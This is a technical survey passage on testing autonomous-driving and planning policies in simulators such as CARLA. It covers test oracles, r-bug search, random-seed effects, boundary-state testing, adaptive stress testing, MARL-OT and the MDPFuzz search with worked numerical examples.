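### Bounds from states already solved

The relaxations for π-fuzz have to be designed by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives them automatically for classical planning, where a formal model lists every action and its effects. It uses simulation relations, because proving that a state is a bug is otherwise as hard as finding the best plan from it. Roughly, one state simulates another if every move available from the second can be matched by a move from the first that leads to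 a state at least as good.

One of the resulting oracles is the bound maintenance oracle, which Eisenhut and colleagues also use in their later work on fuzzing. For each state t it stores an upper bound u(t) on h*(t), the cost of the cheapest plan from there. Suppose it knows a plan of cost 5 from state s, so that u(s) = 5, and the comparison of the two states shows that t is cheaper to solve than s by at least 2. Then

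h*(t) ≤ h*(s) − 2 ≤ 5 − 2 = 3.

If the tested policy needs 4 from t, it has a bug there, and nobody has had to find the best plan.

For crash testing, the cost can be 0 for a run without a crash and 1 for a run with one. A bound of 0 then means that some run avoided a crash, and the bound also applies to every state known to be at least as easy. The successful run can come from the tested policy, a reference policy or a search. A tester could therefore combine the last two methods. If CaRL drives through a scene without crashing, and removing one car makes that scene easier, a crash by Roach in the easier scene is a bug even though CaRL never drove there.

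If the comparisons between states are correct, the oracle is sound, meaning that every bug it reports is real. It is also incomplete, meaning that it can miss bugs. In the example, if the lowest possible cost from t is 1 and the policy's cost is 3, the policy's cost is 2 higher than necessary, but the oracle misses this because the bound of 3 is too loose.

A test that confirms no bugs is hard to interpret. Eisenhut and colleagues ran their oracle on about 3,000 test states in Gripper, a planning task where a robot carries balls between rooms, and it confirmed no bugs. The policies may have been optimal there, or the bounds may have been too loose to confirm any bugs.

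None of this is likely to work in CARLA. The simulator can simulate what happens after an action, but it has no list of actions and their effects from which a program could derive that one traffic scene is easier than another. A tester would have to supply these comparisons, with the same risks as in π-fuzz.

### Changing a few of the policy's decisions

Jain and colleagues search directly for an alternative policy that stays safe whatever the environment does and departs from the tested policy at most r times in any run. If the tested policy is unsafe in a state where such an alternative exists, they call that state an r-bug.

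Take the policy that begins braking only after 1.5 s, starting 90 m from a stationary car at 30 m/s. It makes ten decisions a second, and its brakes deliver 8 m/s². Suppose that someone overrides its first few decisions with full braking and then hands back control, and that the policy coasts until 1.5 s as before. If the override lasts T seconds, the car needs

d = 101.25 − 42T + 8T²

metres to stop. Two decisions (T = 0.2) bring the distance down to 93.2 m, which is not enough. Three bring it down to 89.4 m, and the car stops just in time. With braking as the only alternative, this state is a 3-bug but not a 2-bug. Waiting until the last possible moment, at 1.1 s, would take four changed decisions.

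If r is small, a local correction would be enough. But r also depends on the control rate. At twenty decisions a second, the same correction takes six changes, even though the driving is no worse.

Their search, TarjanSafe, works like this:

1. It starts in the suspect state with a budget of r changes.
2. It tries the available actions one at a time. Any action other than the tested policy's own choice uses up one change.
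3. For each action it examines every possible outcome, and continues from there with the remaining budget.
4. If any outcome leads unavoidably to an unsafe state, it drops the action and tries the next.
5. If the search comes back to a state it is already exploring, with the same budget, it treats the loop as provisionally safe. A car that circles for ever without crashing has met the safety condition. The loop counts as proven only once its other outcomes have turned out safe too.

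A positive answer is sound because the search has found a safe alternative. A negative answer with a finite r shows only that no safe policy exists within r changes. Some bugs need more changes than any finite limit allows. For example, a policy that drifts towards the kerb on every lap of a roundabout may need one correction per lap for as long as it keeps circling.

With no limit on r, the search can determine whether the policy or the situation is at fault. If it finishes without finding a safe alternative, none exists in the model, and the situation is at fault. A parked car, a reference policy or a comparison with harder traffic can only show that a crash was avoidable.

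Jain and colleagues ran the searches on up to 1,000 states from each benchmark. The benchmarks included one about following a car and several with a truck that must not drive off either end of a line. They allowed 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory per state, but the search took a fraction of a second for nearly all states. Limiting the search to one or two changes to the original policy confirmed far fewer bugs and saved no time. The unlimited search often finds a safe loop quickly, whereas a policy limited to a fixed number of changes cannot depart from the original inside a loop, because each lap would use up another change.

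CARLA provides neither of the things that make this fast. TarjanSafe needs every possible outcome of an action, but CARLA returns only one. It also needs a finite list of actions, so a tester would have to divide steering and acceleration into steps. Five settings for each give 25 combinations, 24 of which differ from the policy's choice. Trying each alternative once at each of 100 decisions would take 2,400 runs, or 12 hours at 18 seconds a run, for a single crash and r = 1. Changing two decisions would take nearly three million runs. The tester would need to concentrate on the last few seconds before the collision, and even then the result would hold only for the traffic that occurred in those runs.

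### When one run is luck

Most of these proofs depend on a run from a given state always ending the same way, or on the tester having fixed the random seed. CARLA's traffic varies from run to run unless the tester prevents it. Mazouni and Gotlieb knew of no way to eliminate this variation completely, but CARLA's traffic manager, which drives the other vehicles, has a deterministic mode. To use it, the tester runs the simulator in synchronous mode, where each step waits for the tester's program, and sets a seed for the other vehicles' choices. Without these settings, if Roach crashes and CaRL doesn't from the same initial state, the two policies may have faced different traffic.

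Suppose each policy gets one run from a state in random traffic, and the tester counts a bug if the tested policy crashes and the reference does not:

| Situation | Tested policy crashes | Reference crashes | Chance of a counted bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car swerves in; nobody can avoid it | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| The policy mishandles some lane changes | 10% | 1% | 9.9% |
| An oncoming car swerves left or right at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
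| The policy always drives into a fence | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The tested policy has a weakness only in the second and fourth rows, but the first and second rows produce counted bugs at almost the same rate. When the tested policy crashes in the first situation, the reference gets through nine times out of ten, which seems to confirm that the crash was avoidable.

More attempts make this worse. Suppose a policy crashes in 99% of runs from every harder version of a state, and the tester has not fixed the random seed. Over 500 attempts, the policy has a more than 99% chance of avoiding a crash at least once. Under π-fuzz's rule, that one lucky run is enough to classify the original crash as a bug.

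Fixing the random seed removes this error, but the result then applies to only one course of events. Eniser and colleagues use the term "seed-bug" for a failure that some policy could have avoided under the same seed, and they state that it need not be a real bug. In the third row of the table, a policy that steers left can be right under one seed and wrong under another, and no policy does better on average. In the games Eniser and colleagues tested, most of the states where π-fuzz found seed-bugs also had real bugs. They use seed-bugs mainly because checking them is much faster than estimating crash probabilities.

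In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a version of the oracle that repeats its runs. They run the policy N times from a state and N times from an easier version of that state, then compare the total rewards pair by pair. The easier state counts as a bug only if the policy earned less from it in all N pairs. They also feed the bug states back into training.

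If both states give the same distribution of rewards and ties are rare, this happens by chance with probability 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 3% for N = 5. The highway task has 1,000 pairs of states, so if none contained a bug, five repetitions would still produce about 31 false alarms, and ten would produce about one.

The rule is much weaker at finding occasional failures, because it flags a bug only if the easier state loses every comparison. Suppose the policy crashes in 10% of runs from the easier state and 1% from the harder one, and otherwise earns the same reward from both. The chance that the easier state loses all five comparisons is about one in 100,000, so the rule would almost certainly miss a bug that matters a great deal on the road.

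To find bugs of that kind, a tester has to estimate crash rates. A reference policy helps even if it is far from perfect, because the best possible policy crashes at most as often. If the tested policy's true crash rate is higher than the reference's, at least some of its crashes were avoidable. Repeated runs can establish this to a chosen level of confidence. For example, if the reference completes 60 runs (18 minutes of CARLA) without a crash, its crash rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. If the tested policy crashes in 12 of 60 runs from the same state, its rate is clearly above 5%, and the state counts as a bug for a tester who tolerates a 5% risk.

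The crash that first drew attention to a state should not count towards that state's crash rate, because the tester selected the state for that crash. Suppose 2,000 test states each carry a 2% risk of a random collision that nobody could prevent. Running the policy once from each state gives about 40 crashes, and a single reference run from each of those 40 states will avoid a crash in about 39. A tester who relied on these results would report about 39 bugs in a policy that has none.

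Running both policies another 50 times from all 40 states would show that they crash about equally often, but would take 20 hours. A tester could first run the tested policy five more times from each state and drop every state where it doesn't crash again. That takes an hour and leaves about four of the 40. But the filter would also drop 59% of any states where the policy's true crash rate is 10%.

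## Making the traffic states to be tested

A test oracle can judge only the traffic states the tester gives it. If a policy always brakes too late at 30 m/s but never drives that fast in the tests, even a perfect oracle will not detect the fault.

### Traffic as a list of numbers

Before mutating a traffic situation, a tester has to write it as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the CARLA scenes of Pang and colleagues, the positions and angles of the 100 vehicles make up 300 numbers if each vehicle has two coordinates and one angle.

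MDPFuzz adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each position coordinate. CARLA measures positions in metres, so a vehicle typically moves a little over a metre. That is a small change for one vehicle but not for the whole scene. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, about eight of the 100 vehicles will move more than half a lane sideways. The changes also add up, because a mutant that MDPFuzz keeps can become the seed of further mutants. Without selection, 25 mutations in a row would give each coordinate a standard deviation of 5 m, enough to put many cars in another lane.

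Kang and colleagues describe a CARLA test with 66 numbers, which give the start and end of the route, the weather, the initial state of the ego vehicle and the positions of the other vehicles. They mutate 63 of these numbers, starting from 100 seeds. This vector covers more kinds of change than MDPFuzz's but far fewer vehicles, because 66 numbers can describe at most 33 vehicles at two coordinates each.

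The 63 numbers that describe a scene have no common scale. Moving a parked car by a metre may change nothing, while a new destination sends the ego vehicle down different streets. The tester therefore has to decide separately for each kind of number what counts as a small change. Testing every scene is infeasible, because even two values for each number would give about 9 × 10¹⁸ scenes, which would take five trillion years to run at 18 seconds each.

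The same two groups of researchers encode their other tasks as follows:

| Task | What the numbers describe | What the fuzzer changes |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (Pang and colleagues) | Positions and speeds of the aircraft | Both, for all aircraft |
| BipedalWalker (Pang and colleagues) | A sequence of ground types, such as flat, stairs or stump | The type, by adding a whole number from 0 to 4 |
| BipedalWalker (Kang and colleagues) | 15 numbers, including the terrain | All 15 |
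| MountainCar (Kang and colleagues) | The car's starting position and speed | The position only |

In BipedalWalker, adding 1 to an obstacle's code replaces the obstacle with a different one, which may be nothing like the first. A mutation therefore cannot be small in the way that a shift of one metre is.

MDPFuzz never changes the roads or buildings, so a policy that fails only at an unusual junction will pass unless that junction is already on the map. Pang and colleagues considered mutating roads and buildings, but a tester would have to prepare templates by hand, and the tool would no longer work the same way for every task.

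### Changing only the start

Mutating only the initial state keeps the run coherent but gives the tester little control over what happens later. In MDPFuzz, the earlier scene of a van moving aside at 30 m/s to reveal a stationary car can arise only if the policy accelerates to that speed by itself, ends up behind a van, and is still there when the van changes lanes. A difference of 0.5 m/s in the van's speed shifts its position by 5 m after ten seconds, so the tester cannot reliably produce this scene by changing where vehicles start.

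Longer runs allow more of these moments to occur, but each test takes more simulation time. Pang and colleagues let their imitation-learning policy drive for 200 frames instead of 100, and suggest longer runs for policies that seldom crash. They leave finding realistic changes partway through a run to future work.

### Random walks from a start state

A tester can also reach mid-drive states by letting something other than the policy drive for a while. Steinmetz and colleagues did this for planning tasks, and Eisenhut and colleagues refined their fuzzer in 2024. It builds up a pool of test states:

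1. The pool begins with a single state, the initial state of the task.
2. The fuzzer picks a state from the pool at random, and a walk length between 1 and a maximum L.
3. At each step of the walk, it works out which state every available action would lead to. It ignores goal states and states that it can prove to be dead ends.
4. It picks one of the remaining states at random and moves there. A bias function can make some states likelier than others. If no state remains, the fuzzer abandons the walk.
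5. It adds the state at the end of the walk to the pool and returns to step 2, until the pool holds N states or the time runs out.

Some bias functions have to run the tested policy from every candidate state, which is slow. The fuzzer allows at most 50 policy steps per candidate and 200 per step of the walk, and ignores any remaining candidates once it reaches the second limit. If the policy fails in a run from one of the candidates, the walk goes to that candidate.

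Every state in the pool is reachable, because the fuzzer reached it, but it may not be solvable. The dead-end check discards a state when a quick estimate of its distance to the goal is infinite. The estimate is infinite only when the goal can't be reached, so the check never discards a solvable state, but it misses some dead ends.

Eisenhut and colleagues set L to 5 and N to 100 in their experiments. They used only tasks that the policy could solve from the initial state, yet many nearby states were bugs even without bias. For one family of neural policies, the oracle confirmed bugs in 75% of the pool in Elevator, where the task is to move passengers between floors, but in only 7.6% in Blocks, where the task is to stack blocks. For a second family, the share ranged from 18% to 41%. These bugs include plans that are merely wasteful, so we can infer little from the figures about how often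 a driving policy would crash. They do show that a policy can succeed from the usual starting point and still do badly a few steps away.

With these settings, the states in the pool would stay close to the initial state in a driving task. Walks average three steps, and each starts from a random member of the pool, so by the time the pool is full, a new state is roughly 15 actions from the initial one. At ten actions a second, that is 1.5 seconds of driving. A tester would need much longer walks, or actions that last longer than a tenth of a second.

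For a car, a random walk amounts to a random driver who hands control to the tested policy at an arbitrary moment. Some handovers will come too late for any driver to avoid a crash, and CARLA has no quick way to estimate which ones, so the tester needs a separate check such as a reference policy. Others will leave the car in a position from which a safe driver could recover but which the tested policy would never have reached itself, like drifting towards the kerb at an odd angle. A failure there matters if something else could put the car in that position. A gust of wind or a patch of ice could, so it would be wrong to dismiss such failures, but they should count for less than crashes that the policy's own driving leads to.

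### Boundary states

Random walks spend much of their time in states where the choice of action hardly affects safety. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba et al., 2022) instead looks for states where a single wrong action can make an unsafe state unavoidable. It calls a state bad if every policy that starts there is certain to end in an unsafe state. A boundary state is not bad itself, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

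To find boundary states, they have a search program attempt the task without the tested policy:

1. From the current state, the program tries an action and moves to the state that results.
2. If that state is unsafe, the program goes back one step and tries another action. When every action from a state has failed, it goes back further.
3. When it reaches the goal it stops. The path that got there, without the failed branches, is the reference trace.
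4. A state on the reference trace is a boundary state if the program had to come back to it from a failed branch.

In the paper's worked example, the program starts in s₀ and moves to s₁. From there, action a leads to states s₂ to s₅, which all fail, so the program returns to s₁ and takes action b to s₆. It continues to s₇, fails again in s₈ and s₉, returns to s₇, and then reaches the goal, s₁₀. The reference trace is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, and the boundary states are s₁ and s₇.

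A test replays the reference actions up to a boundary state and then gives the policy control for a fixed number of steps. The test fails if the policy reaches an unsafe state within those steps. The rest of the reference trace is a known safe path from the boundary state, so in a deterministic task the failure was certainly avoidable, and the tester needs no reference policy to show this.

If actions have random outcomes, the program repeats each action often enough to see them all. To see an outcome of probability p with confidence c, it needs

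log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. That confidence applies to each outcome by itself. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions show all ten only about 30% of the time, and one of the missing outcomes may be the crash. The way out is also less certain here, because a reference trace that succeeded once may have been lucky.

#### Boundaries on the road

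In the earlier example, a stationary car is 90 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. A search program that tries coasting before braking will reach a collision, then backtrack one decision (3 m) at a time until the gap is 57 m, where full braking still works. That is a boundary state, and a policy passes the test there only if it brakes fully at once. The driver with a 0.75 s reaction time needs 78.75 m and would fail, so a policy must match a perfect driver to pass tests at the boundary itself.

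Tappler and colleagues also test states a few steps before and after each boundary state on the reference trace. In the example, a test that starts eight decisions earlier begins at 81 m, where the driver with a 0.75 s reaction time can still stop. A tester can therefore set how good the driver has to be by choosing how far to step back.

Another of their test suites goes back k steps from the boundary state and tries every combination of k actions before the policy takes over. This covers more situations, but no longer guarantees that a safe way out is known. A combination may leave the reference trace and lead to a bad state. The test counts as invalid only if the run has already ended when the policy takes over, so a crash just afterwards counts as the policy's failure.

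#### The experiment in Super Mario Bros.

Tappler and colleagues tested their method on deep reinforcement-learning agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros., in which losing a life is the safety violation. One agent could only run fast and jump to the right, another could also run slowly in both directions, and a third had the largest set of moves but could not run left. All had trained for 80,000 episodes. The researchers ran each test ten times and let the agent play for 40 steps after the handover.

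At the boundary states, the agent with the largest set of moves failed about 38% of the tests and the agent with the smallest set failed 10%. Every test suite found violations in every agent. The tests just before and after the boundary also exposed failures that the boundary tests missed. Agents failed least near the start of the level, where they had practised most.

Every test began from a position that the search had picked for being dangerous, so the 38% doesn't measure how often the agent loses lives in ordinary play. The comparison between agents is also slightly uneven. The search used only the simplest agent's two moves, so the tests may have started in positions more familiar to that agent than to the others.

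The researchers also mutated the reference trace by inserting, removing, changing and appending actions. They kept the sequences that earned reward and reached new parts of the level, then let the agent take over after 20, 40, 60 or more actions. This method fuzzes a sequence of actions instead of a vector of positions, and it produces mid-run states that are far from the original path but still reachable.

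The search took a few minutes on a laptop, but searching a driving task would be much harder. In the stationary-car example, every continuation from a gap of 54 m ends in a crash, and the program has to establish this before it backtracks to 57 m. At least 18 decisions remain before the impact, so there are over 260,000 possible sequences of coasting and braking. Merging similar states would reduce the number, as Tappler and colleagues suggest, but each attempt in CARLA would still take considerable simulation time.

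### Traffic that a program steers during the run

In the methods described so far, the other vehicles follow their own rules once the run begins. *Adaptive stress testing* instead lets the tester control part of the environment at every step. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to cars.

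Their test has a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 11 m/s. A second program, the solver, decides how each pedestrian accelerates and how much noise to add to the car's measurements of the pedestrians. The solver looks for the most likely way to cause a collision, and its reward reflects that:

- 0 for a collision;
- −10,000 − 1,000d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian;
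- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how far the chosen movements and noise depart from what the tester's model expects.

Koren and colleagues compared two solvers, a tree search and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Both found collisions, and the neural network found more likely ones with fewer simulation steps. The car followed a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed rule for keeping a safe distance. The car did not respond to people until they were on the road, so people who stepped quickly off the kerb could hit it. Koren and colleagues knew that this driving model was unsafe and used it to show that the method could find the model's weaknesses.

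The "most likely" collision may still be very unlikely. The solver loses less than 5 points for an action 100 standard deviations from the expected one, so it could choose such actions for all 100 steps of a run and lose less than 500. It loses at least 10,000 if it fails to cause a collision. The penalty for odd behaviour therefore helps the solver choose between two crashes, but will almost never make it choose a run without one.

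#### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Eisenhut and colleagues object to all testing in which the environment acts as an adversary, because a pedestrian who is determined to collide with a car will usually succeed.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They had two cars approach a crossing with a pedestrian on each side, and counted a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. All 25 failures that the original method returned were the same: the lead car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

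They tried two changes to the reward. One gives the solver extra reward for a failure whose path differs from those it has already found. With the same number of search iterations, the results became more varied:

| What went wrong | Original reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian came too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car came too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

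Rewarding variety helped because the solver had found only one kind of crash, and most other kinds involved a mistake by a car. But it does not test whether a crash could have been avoided, and pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures.

The other change addresses fault more directly. It uses Mobileye's RSS rules, which set safe distances and how a car must respond once a distance becomes dangerous. A collision counts only if the car broke these rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. Corso and colleagues tried this with one car and one pedestrian. They drew 1,000 action sequences from each trained solver and kept those that ended in a collision. In the most common type of collision found with the original reward, the car followed the rules throughout. With the RSS reward, the car broke them in every collision, and in most collisions it did so for over a quarter of the run.

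Breaking a rule is different from failing to avoid an avoidable crash. In one collision with the original reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of a car that has slowed but is still driving past. Under RSS the car behaved properly because it did not swerve towards the pedestrian, yet a careful driver might well have stopped to let the person cross. In the example with the RSS reward, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian because the solver has corrupted its measurements. If the rules are applied using the pedestrian's true position, the car is at fault for not reacting to something it could not measure correctly.

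Running a reference policy would be a more direct check of whether a crash was avoidable, but steered traffic complicates it. If the tester replays the recorded movements, the pedestrians head for where the car was in the original run, and almost any change of speed will avoid the crash, so replays tend to overstate how many crashes were avoidable. If the solver may respond to the reference policy, it can force a new crash however well that policy drives, so the test will understate the number.

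#### Surrounding vehicles that work together

Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, steer several cars at once. They train three surrounding vehicles together by reinforcement learning, with rewards for approaching the ego vehicle, staying close to it and finally enclosing it. This happens in a simplified world without roads and takes about 15 minutes. The vehicles then move to MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where each of them goes through these steps again and again:

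1. If the vehicle is in a suitable position relative to the ego vehicle, a rule-based fuzzer takes over and carries out a fixed pattern of manoeuvres. There are four such patterns, drawn from American studies of what happens before real crashes. In one of them, a vehicle ahead in the next lane cuts in and then slows, brakes or changes lanes again.
2. Otherwise, the trained network chooses a movement, and the program translates it into accelerating, slowing, braking or changing lanes.
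3. If the vehicle gets within 2 m of another or leaves the road, it brakes instead, whatever it was about to do.

Liang and Zheng count a violation when the interplay of at least two surrounding vehicles leads the ego vehicle to crash or to behave in an extremely abnormal way, for example by reversing on the road. They compared their method with three others that control the same number of vehicles. One picks manoeuvres at random. Another uses a genetic algorithm to evolve fixed sequences of manoeuvres before the run. The last trains each vehicle by reinforcement learning but without cooperation. On four-lane roads, each method had 200 runs per road type, repeated five times. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation:

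| Road | MARL-OT | Separate learners | Genetic algorithm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Roundabout | 10.3 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Merge | 11.1 | 11.0 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| T-junction | 11.1 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Circular | 14.9 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Crossroads | 9.3 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Mixed | 13.0 | 7.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 136.2% over the best earlier technique, comes from the T-junction. The average improvement over all seven roads is about 60%, and there is almost none where lanes merge. Steering the traffic during the run clearly helped, since both methods that learn to do so beat the genetic algorithm and random manoeuvres on every road. Cooperation between the vehicles helped less, and its benefit varied more from road to road.

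The driver in this comparison was the Intelligent Driver Model, so the table shows how well each method causes failures in a fixed, rule-based driver, not a neural one. Liang and Zheng also ran MARL-OT against a neural policy. Violations occurred in 19% to 31% of runs on four-lane roads and in up to 46% on two-lane roads, but there are no baseline figures for that policy.

Liang and Zheng did not check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the violations. In one of their examples, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle, follows it when it changes lanes, and cuts in again while two others block the remaining space. They write that in such scenes the ego vehicle cannot avoid a violation even when it responds promptly. The manoeuvre patterns make unavoidable violations likely, because a vehicle may begin to brake only 3.5 m ahead of the ego vehicle. A driver with a 0.75 s reaction time,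 travelling at the same speed with the same brakes, would hit it above 17 km/h unless there was room to steer round it.

Other examples look much more like bugs, which makes them more useful to a policy tester than forced collisions. In one, two neighbouring vehicles collide and the ego vehicle then stands still until time runs out, even though the vehicle in front of it drove away long before.

### Which of these states could occur on a road

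The starting states of the crashes MDPFuzz finds pass the simulator's check and look like normal states, so Pang and colleagues argue that these crashes could happen in the real world. Neither fact shows how often such states would occur.

Real drivers keep their distance from each other and stay in their lanes, so their positions depend on one another. Adding noise to each vehicle's position separately does not preserve this dependence. In a queue with gaps of 2 m, a single mutation closes about 8% of the gaps completely. A simulator can reject those scenes, but there is no reason for it to reject a gap of 20 cm or a car straddling two lanes. Both occur in real traffic, but far less often than in mutated scenes.

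Adaptive stress testing attaches a probability to everything it does, but that probability is only as accurate as the model behind it. In the model used by Koren and colleagues, pedestrians hold their course on average, regardless of where the car is or whether they have seen it. Koren and colleagues list a more realistic pedestrian model as future work.

Liang and Zheng asked five experienced testers to rate the realism of violations from each scenario on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median was above 4 in every scenario. The lower ratings went to scenes where a surrounding car stopped for no visible reason or seemed to be blocking the ego vehicle on purpose. Each behavior was caused by one of the program's own rules. These ratings show that the scenes look believable to viewers, but not how common the scenes are. Viewers may also not notice that the crash in a believable scene was unavoidable.

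All of these driving experiments ran only in simulators, so they cannot show whether a failure would recur on a real vehicle. The neural policy that Liang and Zheng tested had also learned to drive in the simulator they used. If a policy drives into a fence in CARLA, the cause may be the way it plans, which would carry over to a real car, or something specific to the simulator, such as the way CARLA draws fences.

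To check whether a simulated failure also happens in reality, a tester could rebuild the scene on a closed track with soft dummy vehicles and run the same policy several times. MDPFuzz's starting states suit this well because the ego vehicle begins at rest. The tester should also rebuild some scenes that the policy got through in simulation. A policy that handles real camera images badly might crash in every scene on the track, which would seem to confirm every simulated failure.

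## How MDPFuzz searches, and what its replication found

MDPFuzz tries about 3,500 traffic scenes in 12 hours of testing in the CARLA simulator. Few of them lead to a crash, so how many crashes it finds depends on which scenes it changes next. Pang and colleagues base that choice on the total reward of a run and the states the run passes through, both of which a tester can see without looking inside the policy.

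### The search step by step

1. For two hours, MDPFuzz draws random valid initial states, which become the first seeds.
2. It runs the policy from each seed and records the total reward, the sensitivity (how much the reward changes if the start changes slightly) and the density of the state sequence (how familiar the run looks).
3. It picks a seed at random, with probability proportional to sensitivity.
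4. It adds random noise to the seed, which gives a mutant.
5. It runs the policy from the mutant for M steps.
6. It computes the density of the new state sequence. If this is below a threshold τ, the run counts as fresh, and MDPFuzz adds it to its statistical model of earlier runs.
7. If the run contains a crash, MDPFuzz saves the mutant in a list of crashes.
8. Otherwise it keeps the mutant as a new seed if the total reward is lower than the parent's or if the run is fresh. It also measures the new seed's sensitivity. It discards all other mutants.
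9. It goes back to step 3 until 12 hours have passed.

A crashing mutant never becomes a seed. This stops the search from repeatedly mutating the same crash, but the parent stays in the corpus, and mutating it again may produce nearly the same crash.

The reward test in step 8 compares a mutant only with its own parent. MDPFuzz adds a mutant with a reward of 75 to the corpus if its parent had 78, but drops one with a reward of 60 if its parent had 55 and the run isn't fresh. A low reward also doesn't always mean danger. A car stuck in a queue is safe but scores badly because it makes no progress, so the search may drift towards traffic jams.

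#### Choosing a seed

To measure a seed's sensitivity, MDPFuzz changes the initial state by a small random amount ΔS and runs the policy again. If the total reward was r before the change and r′ after it, the sensitivity is

E = |r − r′| / ‖ΔS‖,

where ‖ΔS‖ is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared components). MDPFuzz then picks seed k with probability Eₖ / ΣEᵢ.

Suppose the corpus holds two seeds, each with a total reward of 80, and MDPFuzz makes a change of length 0.5 to each. The reward of seed A falls to 65, so its sensitivity is 15/0.5 = 30. The reward of seed B falls to 78, so its sensitivity is 2/0.5 = 4. MDPFuzz then picks A with probability 30/34, or 88%, and B with probability 12%. When small changes strongly affect a run, a further change is more likely to make it end in a crash.

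The formula ignores whether the reward rose or fell, so a seed whose reward jumps from 65 to 80 scores as high as one whose reward drops by the same amount. The score also relies on a single random change to the seed, and in random traffic some of the reward difference is luck. If CARLA's traffic alone shifts the reward by 5 from one run to the next, a seed on which the change had no effect would score 5/0.5 = 10, well above seed B. It would keep that inflated score for the rest of the campaign because MDPFuzz doesn't measure a seed again.

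### How MDPFuzz measures freshness

The obvious way to tell whether a run is new is to compute its distance from every earlier run and take the smallest. Pang and colleagues timed this for CARLA runs of 100 states, with 17 numbers per state. Checking one new run took 5 seconds with 100 stored runs, 54 seconds with 1,000 and 157 seconds with 3,000. Running the policy takes only about 12 seconds per test, so the comparison would soon take up most of the campaign's time.

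MDPFuzz instead estimates the probability density of the new run under a model of the earlier ones. A low density means that few earlier runs resemble the new one. The estimate takes 0.25 seconds, regardless of how many earlier runs there are.

#### Splitting the density of a run

A run of 100 states with 17 numbers each is a point in 1,700 dimensions, far too many for a density estimate from a few thousand runs. The Markov property makes the problem smaller. By the chain rule of probability, the density of any sequence is

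Pr(S₀, S₁, …, S_M) = Pr(S₀) × Pr(S₁ | S₀) × Pr(S₂ | S₁, S₀) × …

Under the Markov property, each factor depends only on the state just before it. A conditional density is the density of the pair divided by the density of the earlier state, so

Pr(S₀, …, S_M) = Pr(S₀) × ∏ Pr(Sₜ, Sₜ₊₁) / Pr(Sₜ).

MDPFuzz therefore needs only two densities for runs of any length: one over single states (17 numbers) and one over pairs of neighbouring states (34 numbers).

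For CARLA, the 17 numbers only approximate the full scene, because they cannot hold the positions of 100 vehicles. Two runs with quite different traffic around the car may produce similar numbers, and they don't determine what can happen next as well as the full scene would.

#### Two mixtures of bell curves

MDPFuzz estimates both densities with Gaussian mixture models. Each is a weighted sum of K bell-shaped components,

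p(x) = Σ φₖ N(x | μₖ, Σₖ),

where N is the normal density, φₖ is the weight of component k, μₖ is its centre and the matrix Σₖ describes its spread. Pang and colleagues use K = 10. In a driving task one component might settle on cars waiting at a standstill, and another on cars cruising straight ahead.

The usual way to fit such a mixture, expectation-maximization, goes through all the data again whenever new data arrive. DynEM, the online version in MDPFuzz, keeps three running averages for each component and adjusts them after each state x:

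- G₀ ← (1 − γ)G₀ + γw
- G₁ ← (1 − γ)G₁ + γwx
- G₂ ← (1 − γ)G₂ + γwxxᵀ

Here w measures how strongly x belongs to the component, and γ, set to 0.01, determines how much a new state counts. The averages give the component's weight (G₀), its centre (G₁/G₀) and its spread (G₂/G₀ − μμᵀ). Suppose a mixture has one component, which covers only the car's speed and has its centre at 10 m/s. One new state at 20 m/s moves the centre to 10.1 m/s, and a run of 100 such states moves it to 16.3 m/s.

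In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a new run has a density of 0.008, just under the threshold τ = 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps the mutant and updates the mixtures. The update raises the run's density to 0.048. Later runs like it will also have densities of around 0.048 and no longer count as fresh.

Suppose a mutant of seed B earns a reward of 85 without crashing. The reward test rejects it because its parent earned only 80, but its density of 0.008 is low enough for it to join the corpus. After the update, MDPFuzz would discard a second mutant with the same reward and a similar run, but it would still keep one with a reward of 70.

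### What Pang and colleagues found in 2022

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five policies. The new task here is Coop Navi, in which three agents have to reach a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. These are the counts from one set of campaigns:

| Policy | Steps per run | Mutations | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,587 | 164 | 46 |
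| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,160 | 89 | 28 |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,695 | 129 | 19 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,628 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 530,805 | 80 | 0.15 |

The campaigns had no random baseline, so these counts alone cannot show how much the search contributed. For the reinforcement-learning driver, an experiment not designed to measure this gives indirect evidence. None of the driver's 1,000 random runs with steering forced for one frame ended in a collision. If the traffic was comparable, the policy's crash rate from random states was probably below 0.3%, against 4.6% for MDPFuzz.

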